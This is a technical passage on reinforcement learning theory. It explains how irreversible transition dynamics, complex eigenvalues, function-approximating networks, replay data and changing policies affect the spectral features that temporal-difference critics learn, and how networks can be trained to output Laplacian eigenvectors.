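Episode resets create such loops. Suppose the agent steps right with probability 0.9 in states 1 to 3, and every step from state 4 puts it back in state 1. The agent circulates, and 87% of its steps are not balanced by a step in the opposite direction. The reset changes the eigenvalues from 1, 0.424, 0 and −0.424 to 1, 0.025 ± 0.876i and −0.950. Loops also arise when the agent falls off a ledge and climbs back by a ladder elsewhere, or uses up an item that reappears only in the next episode.

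A reset affects the critic only if the agent bootstraps across it. If the agent is trained as though the task never ended, the loop is part of the critic's P. Many agents instead leave out the bootstrapped term γV(s′) at the end of an episode, so no value passes from the start of one episode to the end of the previous one. In the corridor, this replaces the last row of P with zeros. The eigenvalues become 0.45, 0.05, 0 and −0.40, all real, and the constant vector is no longer an eigenvector.

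One-way passages don't necessarily destroy the map. Suppose the narrow door in the middle of the corridor lets the agent pass only from left to right, and no reset sends it back. In the long run the agent never visits the left room, so visit frequencies can't be used to test that room for reversibility. P still has a slow mode, (0.72, 0.69, 0, 0), with eigenvalue 0.976. This mode describes how likely the agent is to remain in the left room, and it separates the rooms about as well as the slow mode did with a two-way door.

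### Complex eigenvalues and spiralling errors

P contains only real numbers, so complex eigenvalues come in pairs. If Pv = λv, then replacing i by −i everywhere gives another true equation, with the conjugates of v and λ. Write v = a + ib and λ = x + iy, where a and b are ordinary real patterns over the states. Separating the real and imaginary parts gives

Pa = xa − yb
Pb = ya + xb.

Averaging with P changes the shapes of a and b, but it turns any mixture of them into another such mixture. The two therefore span a plane of patterns that P maps into itself, and this plane replaces two separate eigenvectors.

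In this plane, the error of a table trained by TD spirals toward zero. For an eigenvalue λ = x + iy, the factor exp(−t(1 − γλ)) shrinks the error at rate 1 − γx and rotates it by γy radians per unit of time. The rate of shrinking depends on x but not y, so Le Lan and colleagues order eigenvalues by real part when they define the top subspace.

The smoothness relation still holds with a small change. For a complex eigenvector whose eigenvalue has real part x, the average squared change over one step, divided by the average squared size, is 2(1 − x). A pair with x near 1 varies slowly along the agent's path, so it makes sense to call it a pair of slow modes.

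### Two features on a three-state loop

Le Lan and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three states that the agent visits in a fixed order, 1, 2, 3, 1 and so on:

```
        to 1   to 2   to 3
from 1    0      1      0
from 2    0      0      1
from 3    1      0      0
```

The eigenvalues are 1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i. At γ = 0.9, the error in the plane of the complex pair shrinks at rate 1.45 and takes about 8 units of time to make a full turn. By then it has shrunk by a factor of more than 100,000, so the spiral would be hardly noticeable in this table.

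Suppose a critic has two features, learns to predict visits to every state and keeps its heads at their best fit. The only two-dimensional space of real patterns that this P maps into itself is the plane of the conjugate pair. That plane doesn't contain the constant, so the features can't settle on the constant and one more direction, the outcome predicted by the theorems for real eigenvalues. The plane itself is an unstable resting point. At γ = 0.9, a small amount of the constant added to the features grows at rate 0.50.

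We can follow the motion exactly if one feature starts as the constant and the other as a pattern u of length 1 in the plane. The constant feature stays where it is. Substituting the best-fitting heads into the feature update shows that u turns without changing length, at a speed of

γy / (1 − γx)²,

which is 0.37 radians per unit of time here. A full turn takes 17 units, and the turning never stops. When Le Lan and colleagues plotted the subspace of such features at five moments late in training, it was still rotating.

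If u starts as (0.82, −0.41, −0.41), it peaks at state 1. A third of a turn later it peaks at state 3, and after another third at state 2. The peak moves against the agent's direction of travel, as TD corrections do. Someone who inspected this feature at a single checkpoint could label it a detector for state 1, and would have to relabel it at the next.

Le Lan and colleagues prove that all the rotated versions are equally good for learning a value function by TD, in that they give the same squared error averaged over random rewards that favour no direction. The head weights turn with the features and compensate for the rotation.

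Although the average error is the same at every angle, the error for a particular reward depends on the angle. When u lines up with the non-constant part of V, the prediction is exact. At the worst angle, the squared error is 1.29 times the square of that non-constant part, so leaving u out would be better. Because no angle is better in general, a single checkpoint is little evidence of what the critic tends to represent. Its predictions for a given reward can still be better at some checkpoints than at others.

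The endless rotation also depends on the critic having more value functions to predict than its features can represent. With three features, the critic could represent every value function exactly, so the TD errors would vanish and the features would stop changing. The features of an ordinary single-reward critic can stop changing in the same way.

### Longer loops and phase

In a loop of twelve states, like the hours on a clock, the pair of eigenvalues with the largest real part is 0.87 ± 0.5i. Its plane contains the patterns cos(30° × s) and sin(30° × s), where s is the state's number. Both patterns vary slowly, with an average squared change per step of 0.27 times their average square.

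Together, the two patterns place the states on a circle, and each step moves the agent 30° around it. They encode the agent's phase, or how far around the loop it is. Either pattern alone is ambiguous. For example, the cosine has the same value at 2 o'clock and 10 o'clock, so a critic with only that feature couldn't distinguish those two states.

The loop need not be strictly one-way. If the agent steps forward with probability p and backward with probability 1 − p, the eigenvalues of this pair are

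0.87 ± 0.5(2p − 1)i.

The real part of the eigenvalues and the plane don't depend on p. At p = 0.5 the walk is reversible, both eigenvalues are 0.87, and every pattern in the plane is an eigenvector, so two features can settle on the constant and any one of these patterns. At p = 0.51 the second feature rotates forever, at a fiftieth of its speed on the one-way loop.

Clockwise and anticlockwise travel give the same plane, so the subspace the features span doesn't show which way the agent moves. But the value function does depend on the direction. Suppose each step from state 12 earns a reward of 1. On the one-way loop at γ = 0.9, V climbs from 0.44 in state 1 to 1.39 in state 12, then drops back to 0.44 at the next step. For a random walk on the same loop, V has a symmetric peak.

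The sudden drop also makes V less smooth. Excluding the constant, the slow pair accounts for 62% of the squared variation in V on the one-way loop, compared with 80% for the random walk. V still resembles a map, but less closely, so topology features are somewhat easier to distinguish from reward-specific ones.

### What can replace the eigenvectors?

One option is to use singular vectors, which are always real and always perpendicular. Another is to symmetrise the chain by averaging P with the matrix of the backward film, which gives ½(P + D⁻¹PᵀD). A Schur basis keeps the subspaces of the eigenvectors but describes them by perpendicular directions, chosen so that the first few always span a set that P maps into itself. (For a real basis, the two directions of a conjugate pair have to enter together.)

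For a reversible chain in its long-run state, the Schur basis, the eigenvectors and the symmetrised matrix all give the same subspaces. Tang and colleagues describe a three-state environment that pulls the methods apart:

```
        to 1   to 2   to 3
from 1    0     1/2    1/2
from 2    0     1/2    1/2
from 3    1      0      0
```

This chain isn't reversible, since the agent steps from 1 to 2 but never from 2 to 1. Its eigenvalues are still real (1, 0 and −0.5). For every method in the table below, one of the top two directions is the constant vector. The table lists the other direction and its squared overlap with the direction in the top row, using γ = 0.9 for methods that depend on the discount.

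| Method | Direction besides the constant | Squared overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Eigenvectors of P by real part, or the Schur basis in that order | (0, 0.71, −0.71) | 1 |
| Left singular vectors of the SR | (0.29, −0.81, 0.51) | 0.87 |
| Left singular vectors of P | (0.41, 0.41, −0.82) | 0.75 |
| Eigenvectors of the symmetrised matrix | (0.41, −0.82, 0.41) | 0.75 |
| Right singular vectors of P | (0.82, −0.41, −0.41) | 0 |

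The top row is the only stable choice for TD learning with a full set of equally strong cumulants, and Monte Carlo learning finds the second row. In the rows for P's singular vectors, the left singular vectors give states 1 and 2 equal values because those states have the same future. The right singular vectors give states 2 and 3 equal values because those states have the same past, meaning that the agent enters both equally often from the same states.

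One-way loops expose weaknesses in two of these methods. On a loop of any size, P only moves the entries of a pattern around, which leaves the pattern's norm unchanged. All of P's singular values are therefore 1, and the smoothest pattern ties with the most jagged. The SR does better because it adds up many steps, and jagged patterns partly cancel in the sum. On the twelve-state loop, the SR's singular values are 10 for the constant pattern, 2.0 for the slow pair, 1.05 for the next pair and less for the rest.

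The symmetrised matrix ranks the patterns correctly on the loop, but it is the same for clockwise travel, anticlockwise travel and a random walk. The slow pair's eigenvalues change from 0.87 ± 0.5i to a repeated 0.87, which removes all information about rotation. The method also doesn't show that keeping only one pattern from the pair would leave a set that the original P doesn't preserve.

Some transition matrices have too few eigenvectors to form a basis, even counting complex ones. If the corridor's agent always steps right and stays in state 4, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, but there are only two independent eigenvectors: the constant and a spike in state 1. A chain takes the place of the missing two, in which P turns a spike in state 3 into a spike in state 2, then into a spike in state 1, and then into zero. The corresponding part of the matrix is called a Jordan block. Lyle and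 Rowland note that their results extend to such matrices, with the subspaces of Jordan blocks in place of eigenvectors.

In this corridor, a Jordan block describes how TD passes an error backward. If only state 3 starts with an error, of size 1, then at γ = 0.9 and t = 5 the errors in states 3, 2 and 1 are 0.007, 0.030 and 0.068. The largest error is now in state 1, the state furthest from the end.

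Noise usually removes Jordan blocks. If one step in a hundred goes the wrong way, the triple eigenvalue of 0 splits into 0.14, 0 and −0.14, and the chain becomes reversible. In an experiment with a 30-state chain, Lyle and Rowland made one action in a hundred random so that P would satisfy their assumptions. But an eigenvalue that moves by 0.14 when the probabilities change by 0.01 is hard to estimate from experience, and so are its eigenvectors. For an agent that moves almost deterministically, it is safer to look for whole subspaces than for individual eigenvectors.

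### Predicting backwards as well as forwards

Tang and colleagues used their three-state environment to show where self-predictive learning can fail. The same features must serve as both the prediction's input and its target, but different patterns suit the two roles when the left and right singular vectors differ. In 100 runs from random starting features, the objective mostly stayed at its initial value.

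The proposed remedy, bidirectional self-predictive learning, trains two sets of features. The first set predicts the second set's values at the next state, and the second set predicts the first set's values at the previous state. Each set has its own linear predictor, which is always at its best fit, and a stop-gradient keeps gradients from flowing through the targets. Under these conditions, the feature vectors keep their lengths and the angles between them during training, as they do in the one-directional method.

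The theory requires the columns of P to add up to 1, like its rows, so that Pᵀ is a valid transition matrix for the environment run backwards. This condition is weaker than symmetry, and one-way loops satisfy it. If the features within each of the two sets, Φ and Φ̃, start out perpendicular to each other with length 1, the sum of the squared entries of ΦᵀPΦ̃ never falls during learning. This sum is largest when the two sets are the top pairs of left and right singular vectors of P. In the three-state environment, the sum rose steadily.

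But the guarantee concerns singular vectors, so it has the same weakness they do. On a one-way loop, any Φ reaches the maximum if Φ̃ is the same set of patterns shifted by one state, so the method could reach it with jagged features.

Tang and colleagues also added backward prediction to BYOL-RL, a deep agent that already predicts its own future features, and trained it on 30 tasks in 3D environments. With three runs per version, the agent performed about equally well overall with and without backward prediction. Adding it raised the score by up to 0.4 on some tasks, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance, and lowered it on others. These scores don't show whether the features had moved towards singular vectors.

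### Do spectral features keep TD learning stable?

The choice of subspace affects stability as well as accuracy. If the features are fixed and TD trains only the head, the head's weights can grow without limit when training is off-policy. In off-policy training, the states TD updates come from a different policy than the one whose values the critic predicts.

In a two-state example, the agent always moves from the first state to the second and then stays there, but both states are updated equally often. All rewards are zero, the discount is 0.9, and the critic has one feature, which is 1 in the first state and 2 in the second. With head weight w, the predictions are w and 2w. The TD target is 0.9 × 2w = 1.8w in both states, so the errors are 0.8w and −0.2w. Multiplying each error by its feature and adding the results gives 0.8w − 0.4w = 0.4w. Any nonzero w therefore keeps growing in magnitude,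 although the correct value is zero.

Ghosh and Bellemare (2020), in *Representations for Stable Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, asked which features rule this out. The head weights follow a linear equation with the matrix ΦᵀΞ(I − γP)Φ, which doesn't include the reward. Learning is stable exactly when all the eigenvalues of this matrix have positive real parts.

Features that span an invariant subspace satisfy PΦ = ΦB for some small matrix B. If they are also orthonormal under the weights Ξ, so that ΦᵀΞΦ = I, the matrix that determines stability simplifies to I − γB. The eigenvalues of B are eigenvalues of P, none of which has a real part above 1, so learning is stable whatever policy supplied the data. The Schur basis always meets these conditions, but the singular vectors of P or of the SR don't in general.

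The condition on size and correlation is essential because one set of features may be stable while another with the same span is not. Subspace overlap does not measure this difference.

Ghosh and Bellemare tested the candidates in a four-room grid, evaluating a near-optimal policy from data that a uniformly random policy had collected. Singular vectors of the SR had low error but were unstable for most small numbers of features. The symmetrised matrix can have eigenvalues of 1/γ or more off-policy. Discarding all the eigenvectors with those eigenvalues ensured stability but permanently reduced accuracy, because those eigenvectors carried information about the reward. The Schur basis was stable and fairly accurate, but estimating it took about ten times as much data as estimating the singular vectors or the symmetrised eigenvectors.

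An orthogonal basis for the Krylov vectors r, Pr, P²r, ... performed well on every measure, but constructing it requires knowing the reward. The plain Krylov vectors span the same space and had the same error, but their stability was very different. These results do not show that a critic learns invariant features by itself, because Ghosh and Bellemare computed or trained the features before fitting the head.

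Irreversibility does not cause these failures. When the data come from the policy that the critic evaluates, TD with a linear head is stable under mild conditions, whether or not the chain is reversible. Lamperski weakens those conditions further for a setting without discounting, in which the critic predicts rewards relative to their long-run average. There, the chain only has to be irreducible, which for finitely many states means that the agent can get from any state to any other, and the features have to be linearly independent, with no combination of them constant.

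How fast the head learns depends on a spectral gap, and irreversible chains have more than one kind. The absolute gap is 1 minus the largest magnitude of any eigenvalue other than the constant's. The Dirichlet gap is 1 minus the second-largest eigenvalue of the symmetrised chain. On the one-way loop of twelve states, the absolute gap is 0, because the agent's position never becomes random, but the Dirichlet gap is 0.13. Lamperski shows that the Dirichlet gap is the one that bounds TD's convergence. On this loop, with uncorrelated features of variance 1, every component of the head's error shrinks at a rate of at least 0.13.

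The symmetrised matrix discards the direction of travel but still determines the slowest possible rate of learning. It also determines how smooth any given pattern is, because the average squared change over one step is the same whether the transitions run forwards or backwards.

### Comparing a critic with an irreversible environment

To test whether a critic contains a map, an analyst has to choose how many eigenvectors, K, to compare it with. A careless choice does little harm in a reversible environment. On the loop of twelve states, however, the top subspaces have 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 or 11 dimensions, so setting K to 2 or 4 splits a conjugate pair and leaves an arbitrary direction in the comparison set. A critic that perfectly represents the other half of the pair would then get an unfairly low score. K should therefore fall where the real parts of the eigenvalues drop, so that the set includes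 both a and b from every pair.

The analyst should compare whole subspaces, because a single unit might follow any mixture of the sine and the cosine. Comparing several checkpoints helps to distinguish a feature that has settled from one that is still rotating. If the critic has too few features for a complete pair, even its subspace will keep changing. On the three-state loop, the overlap between the two-feature critic's subspaces at two checkpoints can be as low as 0.5, and all of that overlap comes from the constant.

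We can estimate the matrix B without P by recording the features at successive states and fitting the best linear prediction of the next features from the current ones. A small prediction error means that the span is nearly invariant, and complex eigenvalues of the fitted matrix mean that the features rotate as the agent moves. But this rotation describes the agent's path through the features, so it doesn't prove that the critic represents the direction of travel.

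The chain's distance from reversibility is also worth reporting. Let F(s, s′) be the share of all steps that go from s to s′. The sum of |F(s, s′) − F(s′, s)| over all pairs of states, each counted once, is the share of steps not balanced by a step in the opposite direction. It is 0 for a reversible chain, 0.87 for the corridor with resets and 1 for a one-way loop of three or more states. With few observations per pair, chance imbalances inflate the figure, so a reversible chain simulated for the same number of steps is a useful baseline.

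Counting transitions is impossible when the states are images. A classifier can instead learn to tell whether two successive images are in the right order. If half the pairs are reversed, the best possible accuracy is 50% plus half the unbalanced share, or about 94% for the corridor with resets. An imperfect classifier will underestimate the imbalance, so an accuracy near 50% is weak evidence that the chain is reversible. A high accuracy on new data is good evidence that it isn't.

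## Does the theory carry over to real networks and changing policies?

Most of the theorems so far assume that the critic can set each state's features separately and that the agent's policy never changes. In a deep agent, all states share one network, and some states get far more updates than others. The policy changes as the agent learns, the targets often come from a delayed copy of the critic, and many targets use the value of the best next action instead of an average over the policy's actions.

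### States that share a network

When a network corrects its prediction for one state, its predictions for other states change too. Let K be the matrix whose entry in row s and column s′ is the amount by which an update at s′ moves the value at s. If K stays fixed during training, the averaged TD rule becomes

dV/dt = K(r + γPV − V),

and the matrix K(I − γP) determines how the error decays. Lyle and colleagues point out that its eigenvectors generally have no simple expression in terms of those of K and P.

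The corridor shows how much K can matter. Suppose an update of size 1 in state 2 raises state 2 by 0.5 and each neighbour by 0.25, and an end state keeps the share that would have gone through the wall. Then K is (I + P)/2, which has the same eigenvectors as P. The table compares the decay rates at γ = 0.9 under this mild sharing with those of a lookup table. Strong sharing applies the same smoothing twice.

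| Eigenvalue of P | Lookup table | Mild sharing | Strong sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 0.707 (slow mode) | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| −0.707 | 1.64 | 0.24 | 0.035 |

When a network generalises strongly between neighbouring states, it takes longest to learn the most jagged pattern, so the error lines up with that pattern instead of the constant one. Such a network can therefore learn patterns in a different order from a table.

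Sharing can also make learning unstable if the agent never updates some states. Lyle and colleagues simulated a one-way loop of 50 states with a reward at state 25, and updated only states 1 to 40. The values of the other ten states changed only through K, but TD still used them in its targets. At γ = 0.99, TD's estimates diverged when K spread updates widely, but Monte Carlo estimates with the same K did not.

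A fixed K describes extremely wide networks with a particular output scaling, known as the neural tangent kernel regime. Their features barely change during training, so this regime can't show how training shapes features. In *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2020) analysed very wide two-layer networks with a different scaling that lets the features move. Their analysis is called a mean-field theory because it tracks the distribution of hidden units instead of each unit. They proved that TD, with a fixed policy and data from its long-run distribution, minimises the projected Bellman error, which is the gap between the critic's output and the function closest to its target that the network can represent. They call the resulting features optimal, but only for predicting the critic's one reward, which doesn't require eigenvectors.

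### What one update adds to a ReLU network

Li and colleagues analysed two-layer networks of finite width in a family of environments built so that the average TD target always has a known form. Each episode has H stages, and at each stage the agent sees a point x on a sphere in d dimensions and picks an action. The next point is random, and D − 1 hidden quadratic functions of x shift its distribution slightly away from uniform. (A quadratic function is a weighted sum of products of coordinates, such as x₁² − x₂².) Rewards depend on the same functions. Whatever values the critic assigns to the next stage, its average target at the current stage is a constant plus a mixture of these quadratics.

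The critic's only input is x. It has a separate network for each stage, with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output their weighted input when it is positive and zero otherwise. All its predictions start at exactly zero. The agent collects new episodes with random actions, takes a single gradient step on all the weights, copies the critic to compute the next targets, and repeats.

If the target contains a strong enough quadratic signal, the first step provably moves the hidden features towards that signal. Li and colleagues separate this from changes in the head by reading the features through the original random head weights before and after the step. The change in output correlates positively with the quadratic part of the target.

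They also compared the full step with one that trains only the head, using the same starting weights, data and step size. Leaving aside sampling noise and finite-width effects, the full step in d dimensions moves the prediction 2(d + 1) times as far towards the quadratic signal as the head-only step does. In ten dimensions the factor is 22, and the hidden weights contribute 21 of those 22 parts.

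With ten dimensions, two actions and two equally sampled stages, a single step still covers only about 0.4% of the signal. Given enough data and hidden units, some head could nevertheless recover nearly the whole target from the updated features, but it would need weights about 275 times as large as the original ones.

These features depend on both the transitions and the reward. The transitions determine the D − 1 available quadratics, since any other pattern at the next stage averages out to a constant. The reward selects a mixture of them. In the version that Li and colleagues followed over many updates, the final reward depends on one quadratic, and so does the signal at each earlier stage. The other quadratics influence where the agent goes, but they never enter the average target. Changing the reward would change the learned features even if P stayed the same, so the features are reward-specific.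 This agrees with the earlier result that a critic with a single reward only has to represent V.

The quadratics are not slow modes either. The agent never returns to an earlier stage, so all of P's eigenvalues are zero if we exclude the end of the episode. The quadratics correspond to singular vectors of the transitions between one stage and the next. For d = 10 and D = 2, one step of averaging reduces a quadratic to 0.2% of its size, compared with 71% for the corridor's slow mode. The analysis therefore shows that a network can find the patterns that survive a transition, but it doesn't test whether training favours slow patterns over fast ones.

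### The maximum over actions

Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, so no single P describes all of training. While the best action in every state stays the same, learning follows the P of the policy that takes those actions. When the best action changes in some state, the corresponding rows of P change too.

This maximum can create a signal that an average would remove. In the many-update version, only the last stage gives a reward. The critic's values for the two actions there have the form c + βg and c − βg, where g is a quadratic. Their average is c, so a critic that evaluated the random exploration policy would learn only a constant at earlier stages. The maximum is c + β|g|, which correlates with g. The target for the previous stage therefore contains a quadratic signal, even though that stage has no reward.

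Any positive β is enough, so the last stage can supply useful targets long before its own values are accurate. Li and colleagues prove that, with enough data and width, all stages approach the optimal values, up to a shift that is the same for both actions. The number of updates required grows roughly in proportion to H times d.

However, the signal weakens quickly as it passes back to earlier stages. With d = 10 and D = 2, it is at least 480 times weaker at each stage than at the next. The theorem limits the absolute prediction error, so a critic can meet that limit at an early stage while having learned very little of the signal there. Li and colleagues give explicit data requirements under which the features improve at the last two stages. At earlier stages, improvement also requires that the data can resolve the signal.

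### Why deep critics may generalise less

When values are stored in a table, TD learning fits jagged patterns first. Lyle and colleagues argue that a network trained on these jagged early targets learns to treat similar states separately, and keeps doing so after the targets become smoother. In a small test, they trained networks on rapidly varying targets and then on a value function. The networks predicted poorly at states between the training states.

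To study deep agents, Lyle and colleagues defined a measure called update rank. They sample transitions from the agent's stored experience, take one optimisation step on each transition separately, and record how each step changes the values of all the sampled states. The update rank is the number of singular values of the resulting matrix that exceed 10% of the largest. A lookup table has full rank, while a network with a single parameter has rank 1. The measure is fairly coarse. In the corridor, it is 4 for a lookup table, 4 with mild sharing and 3 with strong sharing.

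They measured it in two sets of games:

- **Atari.** In games with frequent rewards, the update rank of a deep Q-network (DQN) started low and rose substantially within the first 5 million frames. Without rewards it stayed low. C51, an agent that predicts the whole distribution of returns, gave similar results.
- **ProcGen.** This benchmark has 16 games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 10 levels of each game, with four runs. One agent, DAAC, had separate networks for its critic and its policy. Early in training, that critic had a higher update rank in every game than the networks that received policy gradients.

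Lyle and colleagues then trained new networks to imitate finished policies, a procedure called distillation. On unseen ProcGen levels, the copies did at least as well as the originals, and clearly better in five games. This fits their explanation, because the copies never trained on early TD targets.

The evidence about critics is less direct. The ProcGen copies were of policies, not critics. When Lyle and colleagues trained new networks on the outputs of a finished Atari critic, the update rank started well below the original's but rose during training. Some of the high rank may therefore come from the complexity of the value function rather than the order in which TD fits it. Lyle and colleagues also did not break down these deep agents' value errors by eigenvector, and update rank does not measure which patterns the features contain.

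In *DR3*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) found another side effect of TD training, which they call feature co-adaptation. They trained critics on 1% of a DQN agent's stored experience from two Atari games and tracked the dot product between the features of successive state-action pairs. It kept growing under Q-learning, even after the average predicted value had settled. It also grew under TD learning with next actions sampled from the policy that had collected the data. When the targets used only the next actions recorded in the data, the dot product stayed low, as it did in ordinary regression on observed returns. The growth therefore depended on bootstrapping from actions that might be missing from the dataset, not on bootstrapping alone.

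This growth could come from slow modes forming, because a slow mode takes similar values at successive states. But the dot product also grows when the features become larger, and a constant feature raises it more than a slow mode of the same size. Kumar and colleagues found that runs with strong co-adaptation typically ended in poor performance, and that penalising the dot product improved several agents.

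### Uneven data and delayed targets

Deep agents usually train on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores past transitions. If Ξ again holds each state's share of the updates, the rule for a table becomes

dV/dt = Ξ(r + γPV − V),

and the error decays according to Ξ(I − γP). If the corridor's critic updates state 4 nine times as often as each other state, the slowest part of the error is no longer constant. It becomes (1.00, 0.95, 0.86, 0.72), which is smallest where the critic gets the most updates.

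Purposeful agents produce much more uneven data. If the corridor's agent steps right with probability 0.9, it visits each state nine times as often as the state to its left, so only one transition in 820 starts in state 1. This policy's slow mode varies mostly at the left end, where the critic gets the least data, so a critic could have low average error without representing that variation well.

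A replay buffer also mixes data from different policies. A critic that scores state-action pairs can take the next action from the current policy, so its P is up to date even though its Ξ reflects earlier behaviour. This is off-policy training, which can make TD unstable. If a critic scores only states and the agent doesn't correct for the age of the data, its P also reflects a mixture of old policies.

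Many agents compute their targets with a target network, a copy of the critic that they refresh only occasionally. Between refreshes, a table moves towards a fixed target. If the copy stays fixed for a time T, this has the same effect as one of the partial sweeps of value iteration described earlier, with a step size of 1 − exp(−T). At γ = 0.9, each error component in the corridor changes by the following factor between refreshes:

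| Eigenvalue of P | T = 1 | T = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant) | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 0.707 (slow mode) | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| 0 | 0.37 | 0.01 |
| −0.707 | −0.03 | −0.63 |

With the longer delay, the most jagged pattern shrinks barely faster than the slow mode and changes sign at every refresh. A target network can therefore change which patterns count as "top". With frequent refreshes, eigenvectors rank by eigenvalue, as in ordinary TD, but with long delays they rank by the eigenvalue's magnitude.

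### When the policy changes

Every convergence result for the top eigenvectors assumes that P stays fixed. If the policy improves during training, P changes, and so do the eigenvectors the features are moving towards. The trace objective never falls under a fixed symmetric P, but it can drop suddenly when the policy changes because it is defined in terms of P. At best, the features follow the current eigenvectors with a delay.

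The delay depends on the gap between the last wanted eigenvalue, λ_K, and the next one, λ_{K+1}. In the many-head theorem, the unwanted part of K features shrinks relative to the wanted part at a rate of at least γ(λ_K − λ_{K+1}). Suppose the corridor's agent switches from a random walk to stepping right with probability 0.9. For two features, the rate under the new policy is 0.38, so a tenfold reduction takes about 6 units of time, or 60 updates of every state at α = 0.1. The agent would need about 49,000 steps under the new policy to update state 1 that many times. This estimate is rough because uneven updates also change the patterns that the features approach.

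In this small example, the old features may still be useful after such a change, because the slow modes of the two policies largely overlap. With the constant removed, their squared overlap is 0.86 if all states count equally and 0.76 if states count in proportion to the new policy's visits.

Lyle and Rowland used the 30-state chain to test how well features carry over between policies. Moving left at the left end earned a reward of 2, and moving right at the right end earned 1. They ran policy iteration, which repeatedly computes the current policy's values and then switches to the actions that look best under those values. For each policy, they took four eigenvectors of P, four left singular vectors of the SR and four random features. They measured the angle between each set's span and the value functions of the other policies.

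The singular vectors generally represented later value functions best, though less well the further apart the two policies were. When Lyle and Rowland added the current policy's value function to each set, the eigenvectors represented the values of the very next policy better than the singular vectors did. This combination resembles TD's estimates on the way to a solution, which are the true values plus a remaining error made up mostly of top eigenvectors. Lyle and Rowland suggest that these intermediate estimates may help an agent adapt to its next policy. But they computed all the features exactly and trained no network on the chain, so the experiment shows which features would be useful but doesn't show whether a critic learns them.

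An agent could avoid tracking a changing P by predicting values for many policies at once. In the limit of many frozen heads, the features depend on the average policy. Lyle and Rowland note that if each head evaluates a randomly chosen deterministic policy, this average is the uniformly random policy, which doesn't change as the agent learns.

In the equations, features can adapt equally well at any point in training, but Lyle found in the 2022 thesis that real networks can gradually lose their ability to fit new targets. Lyle calls this capacity loss. In tests on a sequence of prediction tasks using images of handwritten digits, small ReLU networks lost the most. A critic may therefore respond less to its final policy than to earlier ones. If it has only one reward to predict, its spare feature directions may also keep traces of old policies, because they stop changing once the TD errors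 reach zero. Comparing its features only with the eigenvectors of the final P could miss those traces.

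## How can a network be trained to output these eigenvectors directly?

Checking a critic's features against the slow modes of its environment requires knowing those modes. In the corridor, they come from a full eigendecomposition of P, which gives every eigenvector. The computation grows with the cube of the number of states (*Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning*, 2026), so a million states would take about 10¹⁸ operations on a table of 10¹² entries. Methods that compute only the first few eigenvectors take less work, but they still need P, and an agent that sees images has only a stream of transitions.

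The alternative is a network that takes a state s and outputs K numbers, f₁(s) to f_K(s), one per eigenvector. It learns from sampled transitions and never stores P.

### Keeping successive states close

Wu, Tucker and Nachum (2018), in *The Laplacian in RL*, train such a network with the graph drawing objective, which comes from a method for laying out a graph so that linked nodes sit near each other. The network minimises

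G = ½ × the average over transitions s → s′ of Σₖ (fₖ(s) − fₖ(s′))²

under the condition that the average of fⱼ(s)fₖ(s) over visited states is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise.

G measures how much the features change in one step. Without the condition, features that are constant everywhere would minimize G. The part with j = k stops a feature from shrinking to zero, and the part with j ≠ k stops two features from becoming copies of each other.

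By the smoothness relation for reversible chains, an eigenvector that meets the condition adds ℓ = 1 − λ to G, where ℓ is its eigenvalue in the Laplacian L = I − P. G is lowest when the features span the top K eigenvectors of P, and it then equals the sum of the K smallest values of ℓ.

In the corridor with K = 2, let f₁ be 1 in every state and let f₂ be the slow mode, rescaled to an average square of 1, which makes it (1.31, 0.54, −0.54, −1.31). The random walk has eight equally likely transitions:

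| Transitions | Squared change in f₁ | Squared change in f₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 1→1, 4→4 | 0 | 0 |
| 1→2, 2→1, 3→4, 4→3 | 0 | 0.586 |
| 2→3, 3→2 | 0 | 1.172 |

The average for f₂ is 0.586, so G = 0.293, which equals 1 − 0.707. Replacing f₂ with a left-right split, (1, 1, −1, −1), raises G to 0.5, because all of the change falls on the middle step. Replacing it with the most jagged eigenvector raises G to 1.707.

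A network cannot enforce the condition exactly, so Wu and colleagues turn it into a penalty with weight b:

b × Σⱼₖ (average of fⱼfₖ − δⱼₖ)²

Here δⱼₖ is 1 when j = k and 0 otherwise. Squaring an average is awkward with samples, because the square of a noisy estimate is too large on average. Wu and colleagues avoid this by drawing two states s and u independently and multiplying their two estimates. With φ(s) for the list of K features, the penalty for one such pair is b times

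(φ(s)·φ(u))² − |φ(s)|² − |φ(u)|² + K.

The first term pushes the features of random pairs of states towards right angles, and the next two keep the features away from zero.

The penalty also shrinks the features. If a feature is an eigenvector with Laplacian eigenvalue ℓ, minimizing the two terms together reduces its average square from 1 to 1 − ℓ/(2b). With b = 1, the average square of the corridor's slow mode falls to 0.85. An eigenvector with ℓ above 2b shrinks to zero, so a weak penalty removes the faster patterns.

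A squared difference is the same in both directions, so the objective uses the symmetrised matrix ½(P + D⁻¹PᵀD) and loses the direction of travel. In *Impact of Connectivity on Laplacian Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, Giorgi, Olivieri and colleagues (2026) warn that some papers write this matrix as ½(P + Pᵀ), which is wrong in general. If the corridor's agent steps right with probability 0.9, the rows of ½(P + Pᵀ) sum to 0.6, 1, 1 and 1.4, so the constant vector is no longer an eigenvector. Sampling from the long-run distribution gives the correct weighting, so the mistake affects an analyst who computes the reference by hand more than one who trains a network.

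For critics that score actions, the graph's nodes should be state-action pairs. The corridor would then have eight nodes instead of four. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) trains a graph drawing network on such pairs.

### The right span with arbitrary axes

G depends only on the span of the features. For example, rotating the corridor's two features by 45 degrees gives (1.63, 1.09, 0.33, −0.22) and its mirror image. Each contributes 0.146, so G is still 0.293. Apart from their scale, the rotated features are the two lopsided slopes that the critic with fast heads learned in an earlier example.

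Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing*, break the tie by giving the features different weights:

Σᵢ cᵢ⟨fᵢ, Lfᵢ⟩, with c₁ > c₂ > … > c_K > 0

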